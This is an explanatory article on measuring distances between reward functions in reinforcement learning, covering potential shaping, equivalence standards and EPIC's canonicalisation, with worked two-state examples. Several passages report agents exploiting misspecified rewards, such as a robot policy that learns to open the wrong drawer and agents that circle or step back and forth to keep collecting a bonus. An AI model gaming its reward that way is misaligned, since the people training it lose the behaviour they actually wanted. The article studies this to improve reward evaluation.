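# Measuring the distance between reward functions with EPIC, DARD and STARC

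## Why compare reward functions directly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in its environment to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function defines the task by assigning a number to each step the agent might take. Two reward functions can differ in most of their numbers and still lead to identical behaviour, because some differences, such as a change of units, don't affect which course of action earns the most reward. Other differences can change the behaviour completely, even when they are small.

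Since 2020, researchers have proposed several distances designed to count only the differences that matter. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD, which accounts for how the environment works. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defined a family of distances, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) added SRRD for cases where data are scarce.

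Such distances are needed mainly for learned rewards. Few tasks outside games have a goal that anyone can write down as a formula, so developers fit a reward function to human data. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to find a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Preference learning, the usual method for chatbots, asks people which of two stretches of behaviour is better and fits a reward function whose totals agree with their answers. In a third approach, people score individual time steps and a model learns to predict the scores. In each case the result is often a neural network too complicated to check by reading it, so the developer needs another way to find out how close it came to what people wanted.

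### States, policies and return

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the transition dynamics (the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

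A reward function R(s, a, s') scores each transition from state s, by action a, to next state s'. A policy π is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts nine tenths as much. J(π) is the expected return under policy π, and an optimal policy maximizes J. Regret is the return, measured by the true reward, that the agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one.

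### A two-state example

A very small environment is enough to show where comparisons go wrong. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always succeed. The agent starts in A, and γ is 0.9. On paper there are eight transitions, but only four can occur, since "stay" never changes the state and "move" always does. Four reward functions are of interest:

- R1 pays 1 for every transition that ends in B.
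- R2 is R1 after potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of states; here Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.
- R3 pays 1 for every change of state.
- R4 is R1 plus 4 on the impossible transition (A, stay, B).

| Transition | Can it occur? | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay, A | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move, B | yes | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay, B | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
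| B, move, A | yes | 0 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| A, stay, B | no | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| A, move, A | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, stay, A | no | 0 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| B, move, B | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If R1 is the true reward, the optimal policy moves to B and stays there, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. R2 looks very different from R1, with rewards of 10 for entering B, −10 for leaving B, and 0 for staying in either state. The same policy is still optimal under R2, and its return is still 10, all from the first step. Every policy that starts in A has the same return under both rewards, because the shaping terms cancel along the trajectory and leave only Φ(A), which is zero. R4 also gives every policy the same return as R1, because the agent can never collect the bonus.

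R3 is the exception, because an agent that maximises it moves back and forth between A and B for ever. That earns 10 under R3 but only 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … ≈ 5.26 under R1. The best policy under R1 earns 10 and the worst, staying in A, earns 0, so the regret is 4.74.

### Comparing the numbers

The most obvious way to compare reward functions is to treat each one as a list of numbers and take the L2, or Euclidean, distance between the lists. Over the eight rows of the table, the distance from R1 is 2 to R3, 4 to R4 and about 19.1 to R2. This measure places R3 closest to R1, although R3 is the only one of the three that changes the agent's behaviour, and places R2, a perfect substitute for R1, farthest away.

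No threshold on this distance can separate reward functions that rank policies alike from those that don't. As Skalse and colleagues point out, R and c·R rank all policies in the same order for any positive c, yet the distance between them grows without limit as c grows. Unless R is constant, ε·R and −ε·R rank policies in opposite orders, but the distance between them approaches zero as ε shrinks.

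Putting both rewards on a common scale before comparing them removes the problem of units but leaves the shaping in place. If one divides each list in the table by its own length, R2 and R3 are both at a distance of exactly 1 from R1, so the distance doesn't distinguish the shaped copy from the wrong task.

### Testing on held-out data

Another check, borrowed from machine-learning practice, is to set aside some human judgements and count how often the learned reward agrees with them. Agreement on a test set is evidence only about similar data, but optimisation drives the agent towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the test set. Suppose the testers in the two-state example record only steps out of A. R1 and R3 agree on all of them, so R3 gets a perfect mark. But an agent that maximises R3 leaves A on its first step and arrives in B, where the two rewards disagree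 about both actions.

An overall test figure can hide a reward model's error even when the test data contains examples of it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward model that scores camera images of a robot told to open the middle drawer. On the untrained policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were clumsy attempts that got nowhere, which were easy to tell from successes. Training against the reward model then raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised only the success rate.

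For language models, held-out accuracy is informative, but how informative depends on how the reward is used. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the top-scoring one, and 0.61 for full reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different regret. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models and found correlations below 0.4, some negative.

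Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict results in best-of-n sampling, but results after reinforcement learning also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. Best-of-n sampling only selects among answers the policy already gives, so it stays closer to familiar data than training does.

### Training a policy and scoring it

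The traditional way to evaluate a learned reward function, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on it, run the policy, and judge the resulting trajectories ("rollouts"), using the true reward if it is available. This tests behaviour, which is what matters in the end, but it is slow. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues report that rollouts took just over four hours in a simple control task, compared with 17 seconds for a rough EPIC estimate. Wulfe and colleagues note that the method can also be dangerous if the only way to score an experimental driving policy is to run it on a real road.

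A more serious problem with judging a reward function by training a policy on it is that this tests the reward and the training together. If the policy does badly, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be right and the training may have failed. Results depend on the learning algorithm, the network, the computing budget and many other settings, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that nobody knows which of these choices matter most for an accurate evaluation. When the true reward is unknown, people have to judge the policy's output themselves. Human approval is then used both to train the reward and to test it, so people are likely to miss the same problems both times.

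An agent can also behave well in training when its learned reward function is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C (unrelated to the two states above). The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. In training the agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the rollout method does not detect the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

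R4 has the same kind of hidden flaw. In the two-state environment it passes any rollout test, because it gives every policy the same return as R1. But if the environment changes so that "stay" in A slips into B half the time, the best policy under R4 is to wait in A for a slip, collect 5, move back to A and repeat. That policy earns about 3.4 under R1, while moving to B and staying there would still earn 10.

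Many methods train a policy and a reward together, and the policy can perform well even when the reward is unsuitable for training new agents. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze with two rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

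*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports similar failures with preference learning. In a simulated running task, training the first agent for longer between rounds of feedback improved that agent but made later agents worse. In a smaller two-room environment, one visible cause was that the reward network gave spuriously high values to places the first agent had rarely visited, and some later agents went there.

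Comparing reward functions directly avoids the training step. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this because training in its environments takes too many resources, and because comparing how two rewards rank a broad set of trajectories gives more information than looking only at the few that rank highest.

Comparing reward functions directly has two drawbacks. First, it requires a second reward function to compare with. Benchmarks usually have a true one. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in trained on a large set of human data, or looking for clusters of independently learned rewards that agree, reasoning that a larger cluster is more likely to be right. Second, the comparison doesn't measure how a reward affects learning. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors that change the ranking of policies speed up training,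 and argue that others that preserve the ranking can slow it down. A distance is therefore better evidence that a reward describes the goal correctly than that it will train a policy well.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A useful distance must give zero for R1 and R2 even though they are different functions. The mathematical object that allows this is a pseudometric, a function d that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

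- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Unlike an ordinary metric, a pseudometric allows different objects to be at distance zero. The third condition, the triangle inequality, is useful when learned rewards are compared with a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, then any learned reward is at most 0.05 farther from the true reward than from the stand-in.

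EPIC, DARD, SRRD and the STARC family all follow one recipe:

1. **Canonicalise.** Map every reward function in a class of equivalent ones to a single representative. R1 and R2 must arrive at the same representative, and the procedure has to get there from the reward values alone, without knowing Φ.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the representative by its size, so that R1 and 5·R1 coincide. A representative that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
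3. **Measure.** Take an ordinary distance, such as L2, between the two results.

Skalse and colleagues write c for the canonicalisation, n for a norm (a measure of size) and m for the final metric. The standardised reward is s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), and the distance between R and R' is m(s(R), s(R')). EPIC normalises the rewards and measures the distance in one step, by taking a correlation between canonical rewards.

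The distances disagree mostly about the first step, and R4 shows why. No policy in the two-state environment as it stands reveals a difference between R4 and R1, so they should count as equivalent if only that environment matters. But a slippery floor is enough to reveal a difference, so a comparison meant to hold in any environment should treat them as different.

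## Which reward functions should count as the same

Anyone who compares two reward functions must first decide which differences to ignore. The safest difference to ignore is potential shaping, which turned R1 into R2 in the two-state example, because it doesn't change how policies compare, whatever the environment.

### Potential shaping

Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to every reward. Once discounted, the amounts added in the first three steps of a trajectory are:

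- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next, so the sum telescopes. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total effect on the return is −Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose its start state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. In the two-state example, Φ(A) is 0, so returns from A don't change. If the agent started in B, where Φ is 10, every policy would earn 10 less under R2 than under R1. Staying in B would earn 0 instead of 10, and moving to A and staying there would earn −10 instead of 0, but the gap between the two policies would still be 10. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics.

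Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. They wanted a safe way to give a learning agent hints, because a hint that lacks this form can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at its goal, without discounting. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth for ever earns more than reaching the goal. Adding a penalty of 3 for each move away turns the bonus into a difference of potentials, and the same round trip loses 2. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding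 away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The 1999 paper also proves a converse. If an added term is not potential shaping, then for some reward function and some dynamics, adding it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. Potential shaping is therefore the only kind of addition guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when the environment and the original reward are unknown.

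The converse still allows two particular rewards to rank all policies alike under any dynamics, even if shaping and scaling do not connect them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an example, which can be adapted to states A and B. Two reward functions are zero except when the agent chooses "move" in A. For that choice, the first gives 1 if the agent remains in A and 0.5 if it reaches B, while the second gives 0.5 if it remains in A and 1 if it reaches B. Shaping and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. Yet under any dynamics, both give a positive average reward to "move" in A and zero to every other choice, so they rank all policies alike.

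Two simpler changes also leave the optimal policies unchanged. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which multiplies every return by that constant. Scale does matter, however, when the training objective has a second term, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. The second is adding a constant c to every reward, which is a special case of shaping with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if positive scaling and shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and all start states.

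### Moving reward between next states

In a fixed environment, more differences stop mattering. The agent chooses its action before it knows which state will come next, so its expected return depends only on the average reward of each state and action:

r(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s'), summed over next states s'

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) gave the name S'-redistribution to any change that leaves all these averages the same. Suppose again that "stay" in A slips into B half the time. R1 gives 0 for remaining in A and 1 for slipping into B, an average of 0.5. Changing these rewards to 1 for remaining and 0 for slipping, or to 0.5 for both, would not affect the average or any policy's expected return.

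Impossible transitions have probability zero, so S'-redistribution can change their rewards freely without affecting the average. R4 is therefore an S'-redistribution of R1 in the original environment. It isn't one on the slippery floor, because the average reward for "stay" in A is 0.5 under R1 and 2.5 under R4.

Skalse and Abate proved that, in an environment where the agent can reach every state, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution turns one into the other.

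The "if" half follows from the arguments above. To see why the list is complete, we can describe each policy by its discounted visits, meaning how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is a linear function of these visits, because it is the sum of the visits, each multiplied by the average reward r(s, a). Two linear functions that rank every possible pattern of visits alike must agree on those patterns up to a positive factor and a constant. They can still differ elsewhere, because not every set of numbers is a possible pattern of visits. The visits must satisfy one equation per state, which says that the visits to that state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow in from other visits. Adding a multiple of each equation to the reward changes every policy's return by the same constant, and these multiples are the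 potentials Φ(s).

The theorem gives a direct test for R3. If R3 ordered policies as R1 does in the two-state environment, some positive scale c and some potentials would turn R1 into R3 on the four transitions that can occur:

- "Stay" in A pays 0 under both rewards, so 0 = −0.1Φ(A) and Φ(A) = 0.
- "Stay" in B pays 1 under R1 and 0 under R3, so 0 = c − 0.1Φ(B) and Φ(B) = 10c.
- "Move" in A pays 1 under both, so 1 = c + 0.9Φ(B) = 10c. Hence c = 0.1 and Φ(B) = 1.
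- "Move" in B must then pay 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) = −1, but R3 pays 1.

The last line is a contradiction, so R3 orders policies differently.

### Three standards of equivalence

A user can require two reward functions to have the same optimal policies under all dynamics, the same ordering of policies in one environment, or only the same optimal policies in one environment. A fifth reward function, R5, shows the difference between the last two. It is R1 plus 0.6 for staying in A. The best policy is still to move to B and stay there, for a return of 10. But never leaving A has a return of 6 under R5 and 0 under R1, while moving back and forth has a return of 5.26 under both, so the two reward functions order these policies differently.

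| Standard | Differences it ignores | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same optimal policies, all dynamics | Shaping and positive scaling | same | different | different | different |
| Same ordering of policies, one environment | The above and S'-redistribution | same | different | same | different |
| Same optimal policies, one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | same | different | same | same |

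(The first row leaves out special cases like Skalse and Abate's counterexample.)

The loosest standard, in the last row, requires only that the optimal actions stay the same. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 exactly which changes it allows. One can assign each state any value, then set the rewards so that the originally optimal actions achieve that value and every other action falls short of it by any amount. A disastrous policy can therefore rank above a mediocre one. They also note that practical algorithms often stop short of the optimum, so it is prudent to preserve the whole ordering. For example, an agent that never learned to stay in B would do better under R5 to remain idle than to move back and forth, and that ranking is wrong if R1 is the true reward.

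Two reward functions can also share an optimal policy only because of the environment. Gleave and colleagues show this with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which runs along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff runs along the top row, which carries a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. EPIC, whose scale runs from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff. On the same kind of grid, it gives a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a shaped and rescaled copy that looks quite different.

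The argument for the strictest standard is that a reward learned in one environment often has to work in another, for example when developers train a robot in simulation. Skalse and colleagues proved that rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution in the first environment can differ arbitrarily in the second. For any reward function and any two sets of dynamics, one can choose an S'-redistribution under the first dynamics that produces any desired average rewards under the second, for all states and actions where the dynamics differ. In the two-state example, setting the reward for the impossible transition (A, stay, B) to 2L gives "stay" in A an average reward of L once the agent slips half the time.

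The theorem puts no limit on how large the altered rewards have to be. With a slip rate of one in a hundred, the altered reward would have to be 100L. Small changes in the dynamics are therefore dangerous mainly when a learned reward takes extreme values on transitions that were rare or impossible in training. A neural network might well assign such values to transitions it has no data about.

The strict standard can also penalize a learning method for missing information that its data doesn't contain. Suppose a method learns from a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, following a standard formula for noisy choice. According to the 2022 paper, even unlimited demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and S'-redistribution, so they can't distinguish R1 from R4. The ordering of policies in that environment is therefore a fairer standard for judging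 how well the method used its data. The strict standard is the right one for deciding whether to use the learned reward somewhere else, because the difference between R1 and R4 is a real risk there. A new distribution of start states is less of a worry, since rewards that agree in one environment still agree after such a change, as Skalse and Abate note. EPIC uses the strict standard, and STARC uses the ordering of policies in one environment.

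### Terminal states and discount factors

The telescoping argument requires an infinite trajectory. In an episodic task, where reaching certain states ends the run, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero. It depends on where and when the episode stops, which the agent can influence. With γ = 0.9, ending after one step in a state of potential 10 would add 9 more to the return than ending in a state of potential 0. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state fixes this.

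This rule affects even constant shifts. Adding 1 to the reward at every step until the episode ends gives the agent a reason to delay the end. Shaping that also adds 1 to each ordinary step sets Φ to 0 at the end and −10 in all other states, so it adds 10 on the last step. Its discounted additions then total 10 however long the episode lasts. Someone comparing rewards for an episodic task therefore can't assume that a constant difference is harmless.

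Shaping must also use the same discount factor as the agent. Shaping R1 with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0, still with γ = 0.9, gives rewards of −1 for staying in A, 1 for staying in B, −9 for moving from A to B, and 9 for moving back. An agent that discounts at 0.9 gets a return of −10 from staying in A and −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 from moving to B and staying there, so it prefers B by 10 points, as it does under R1. An agent that discounts at 0.5 gets −2 from staying in A and −9 + 0.5 × 2 = −8 from moving to B, so it stays in A, which is the worst policy under R1.

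In this example the order of policies is correct for any discount factor above 0.8 and completely reversed for any below it, so a small error in the discount factor would do no harm. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that an inverse reinforcement learning method that can't detect shaping at one discount factor can't guarantee the right optimal policies at another, unless all actions have the same effect. They find this surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They expect nearly correct values to give nearly correct orderings, but don't prove this.

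### Equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to learn from

An agent can learn faster from one reward function than from an equivalent one. The ideal potential for fast learning is the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state. Shaping with it makes the average reward zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. In the two-state example, the best return under R1 is 10 from either state, and this shaping subtracts 1 from every reward. The two optimal actions then have a reward of 0, and the other two have a reward of −1.

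Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several basic algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but the agent has to unlearn a misleading one.

Some designers rely on shaping because a poor potential can't change which policy is optimal. Müller and Kudenko build potentials from the judgements of small, error-prone models that compare pairs of images (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). They argue that wrong judgements only reduce the gain in learning speed, whereas using the same judgements as the reward could teach the wrong behaviour.

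Shaping with a potential can also slow learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to cross a nine-by-nine grid. The way was blocked by a wall or a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of seven by seven or five by five squares. There were 160 runs of three million steps each, with ten runs per condition, and only the reward changed between conditions. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest open path. Both were zero in terminal states, so shaping preserved the order of all policies, apart from a small effect of the time limit.

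The measure was the average success rate over the whole of training:

| Obstacle and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the plain task reward with both the smaller view (p = 0.007) and the larger one, where the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499). Agents with the plain reward mostly failed because they never found the gap, and the shortest-path potential leads agents through it. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit on the lava task, and it slowed learning on the wall task with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

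Shaping also made early training more dangerous. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the plain reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. This is because both potentials are zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else, so any step that ends the episode earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 in shaping under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward.

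The study also tested a bonus that is not potential shaping. It rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. All 20 runs with this bonus failed. As in the bicycle example, the agent could keep collecting the bonus without reaching the goal. Stepping back and forth between two squares forever gave a return of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

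The wall task's figure of 0.65 is low because three of the ten runs never learned and went round in loops. The other seven ended with success rates of at least 94%. The difference from the plain reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from a small bonus that this potential gives at every step, even when the agent stands still. They added a constant to the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

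## EPIC, a distance that ignores the environment's dynamics

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, applies the strictest of the three standards, so it ignores only shaping and positive scaling. To compute it, one needs the two reward functions, the discount factor γ and three probability distributions:

- a distribution over states, D_S
- a distribution over actions, D_A
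- a coverage distribution D over transitions, which sets how much each transition counts in the final comparison

The user chooses all three distributions, and none of them has to match how the environment behaves, so EPIC can be computed without knowing the transition dynamics.

### Removing the shaping

The first step replaces each reward function R with what Gleave and colleagues call the canonically shaped reward:

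C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', U, Y)] − E[R(s, U, Y)] − γE[R(X, U, Y)]

Here E means an average over random draws. X and Y are two independent draws from D_S, and U is a random action from D_A. Since Y does not depend on the state or action before it, the average includes transitions that could never happen.

The formula is easier to follow with a shorthand. Let m(s) be the average reward for a transition that starts in s, when the action and the next state are both random, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. Then

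C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Each of the three added terms undoes one effect of shaping:

- Raising the potential of s by 1 takes 1 off every reward for leaving s, so m(s) also falls by 1. Subtracting m(s) cancels the change.
- Raising the potential of s' by 1 adds γ to every reward for entering s', but it also lowers m(s') by 1. Adding γm(s') cancels the change.
- A constant added to every reward would survive these two corrections in part, because γm(s') contains γ times the constant. Subtracting γM removes it.

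To prove that shaping has no effect at all, note first that C is linear, so that C(R + F) = C(R) + C(F). It is therefore enough to show that C turns any shaping term F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) into zero. Write φ for the average of Φ over D_S. The average of F over transitions that start in a state x is γφ − Φ(x), and the four parts of C(F) are:

- F itself: γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ times the average from s': γ²φ − γΦ(s')
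- minus the average from s: −γφ + Φ(s)
- minus γ times the overall average: −γ²φ + γφ

Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. The proof works for any D_S and D_A, but X and Y must come from the same distribution so that the average φ is the same in every line.

Gleave and colleagues' slides describe the canonical reward more simply, as the shaped version of R for which the average reward for leaving any state is zero. The formula brings every state's average to zero by shaping R with the potential m, plus a constant. So C(R) always differs from R by shaping alone, and two reward functions with the same canonical form must differ from each other by shaping alone.

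### The Pearson distance

The second step compares the two canonical rewards. One draws transitions from the coverage distribution D and looks up both canonical rewards for each, which gives two lists of numbers. The Pearson correlation ρ measures how closely the lists follow a straight line. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the lists:

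D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change a correlation, so the distance does not depend on the rewards' scale. The distance runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1, for a reward and its negative.

Geometrically, each canonical reward is a vector with one coordinate per transition. Once each vector is centered by subtracting its mean and scaled to length 1, the correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors, and the Pearson distance is half the straight-line distance between their tips. Because 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2), the Pearson distance equals sin(θ/2).

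This makes the numbers easier to interpret:

| EPIC distance | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 0.71 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | −1 | 180° |

Two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, not 0.5. A small distance requires a very high correlation, since even rewards with a correlation of 0.9 are 0.22 apart.

The square root ensures that the Pearson distance obeys the triangle inequality, which a simpler measure such as 1 − ρ breaks. If three arrows lie in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair has 1 − ρ = 0.29, but the outer pair has 1 − ρ = 1, which is more than the sum of the other two. The Pearson distance is half a straight-line distance, so it always obeys the inequality. In this example, it is 0.38 for each neighbouring pair and 0.71 for the outer pair.

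Gleave and colleagues also describe a variant of EPIC that divides each canonical reward by its norm, then takes half the distance between the results. With the L2 norm, this equals the EPIC distance if both canonical rewards average zero over D. They do when D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. For any other D, one has to subtract the means first. Skalse and colleagues define EPIC only for the independent case, because some of the original theorems fail outside it.

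If a reward R is constant or consists only of shaping, it has no EPIC distance to any reward, because its canonical form is zero everywhere and the correlation is undefined. An implementation of EPIC has to handle this case separately.

### The two-state example

Let all the distributions be uniform, so that each state and action has probability ½ and each of the eight transitions counts equally.

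Under R1, the four transitions that start in A have rewards 0, 1, 1 and 0, so m(A) = 0.5. The four that start in B also average 0.5, so M = 0.5. The correction is 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = −0.5 for every transition. The canonical form of R1 is therefore −0.5 for each transition into A and +0.5 for each transition into B.

Under R2, the rewards for leaving A average 5 and those for leaving B average −5, so M = 0. Moving from A to B has a reward of 10, so its canonical reward is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5. Moving from B to A has a reward of −10, so its canonical reward is −10 + 0.9 × 5 + 5 = −0.5. Calculating the other transitions in the same way gives R2 exactly the same canonical form as R1, without using Φ.

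| Transition | Can it occur? | R1 and R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay, A | yes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| A, move, B | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| B, stay, B | yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| B, move, A | yes | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| A, stay, B | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.05 |
| A, move, A | no | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| B, stay, A | no | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| B, move, B | no | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

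The distance between R1 and R2 is 0. R3 matches R1 on all four transitions that start in A and has the opposite sign on all four that start in B. Their correlation is 0, and their distance is √½ ≈ 0.71. For R4, the correlation with R1 is 0.44, the angle is about 64° and the distance is 0.53.

The plain L2 distance gave the order R3, R4, R2, and EPIC reverses it. R5, which adds 0.6 to R1 for staying in A, has an EPIC distance of 0.22 if the bonus applies only to the transition (A, stay, A).

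When the coverage distribution includes every transition, EPIC is zero only if shaping and positive scaling turn one reward into the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that this condition is slightly stricter than EPIC's purpose requires. The two rewards adapted earlier from Skalse and Abate rank all policies the same way under any dynamics, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.36 with uniform distributions.

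### What impossible transitions do to the distance

The distance of 0.53 between R1 and R4 comes entirely from a transition that the agent can never make.

A user would want a distance that ignores the dynamics if the dynamics might change. Training on R4 produces the wrong behaviour on the slippery floor, and no test in the original environment could reveal this. Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions for this reason. Including them also lets their regret bound cover untested environments.

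The same property is a fault if the dynamics will not change. In that case R4 is a perfect substitute for R1 and R5 is not, yet EPIC places R5 much closer to R1. As the reward for the impossible transition grows, R4's distance from R1 rises from 0.53 towards 0.69. That is close to the 0.71 of R3, which does lead to the wrong behaviour.

Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution makes the problem worse in the two-state example. If D is uniform over the four possible transitions, while D_S and D_A remain uniform, the distance between R1 and R4 rises from 0.53 to 0.67. The impossible transition is no longer compared directly, but it still affects the averages used in canonicalisation. R4's reward of 5 for (A, stay, B) raises m(A) from 0.5 to 1.5, which changes the canonical reward of every transition out of A. Moving from A to B has a reward of 1 under both functions, but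 its canonical reward is 0.5 under R1 and −0.95 under R4.

Gleave and colleagues calculated how large this effect can be. Changing the reward of a single transition (x, u, x') by λ > 0 changes the correction to any other reward by at most

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x')

For R4 this is 4 × 1.45 × ½ × ½ = 1.45, which equals the fall from 0.5 to −0.95. One unusual value has little effect in a large environment. With 100 equally likely states and ten equally likely actions, the same change of 4 would shift the correction by only about 0.004.

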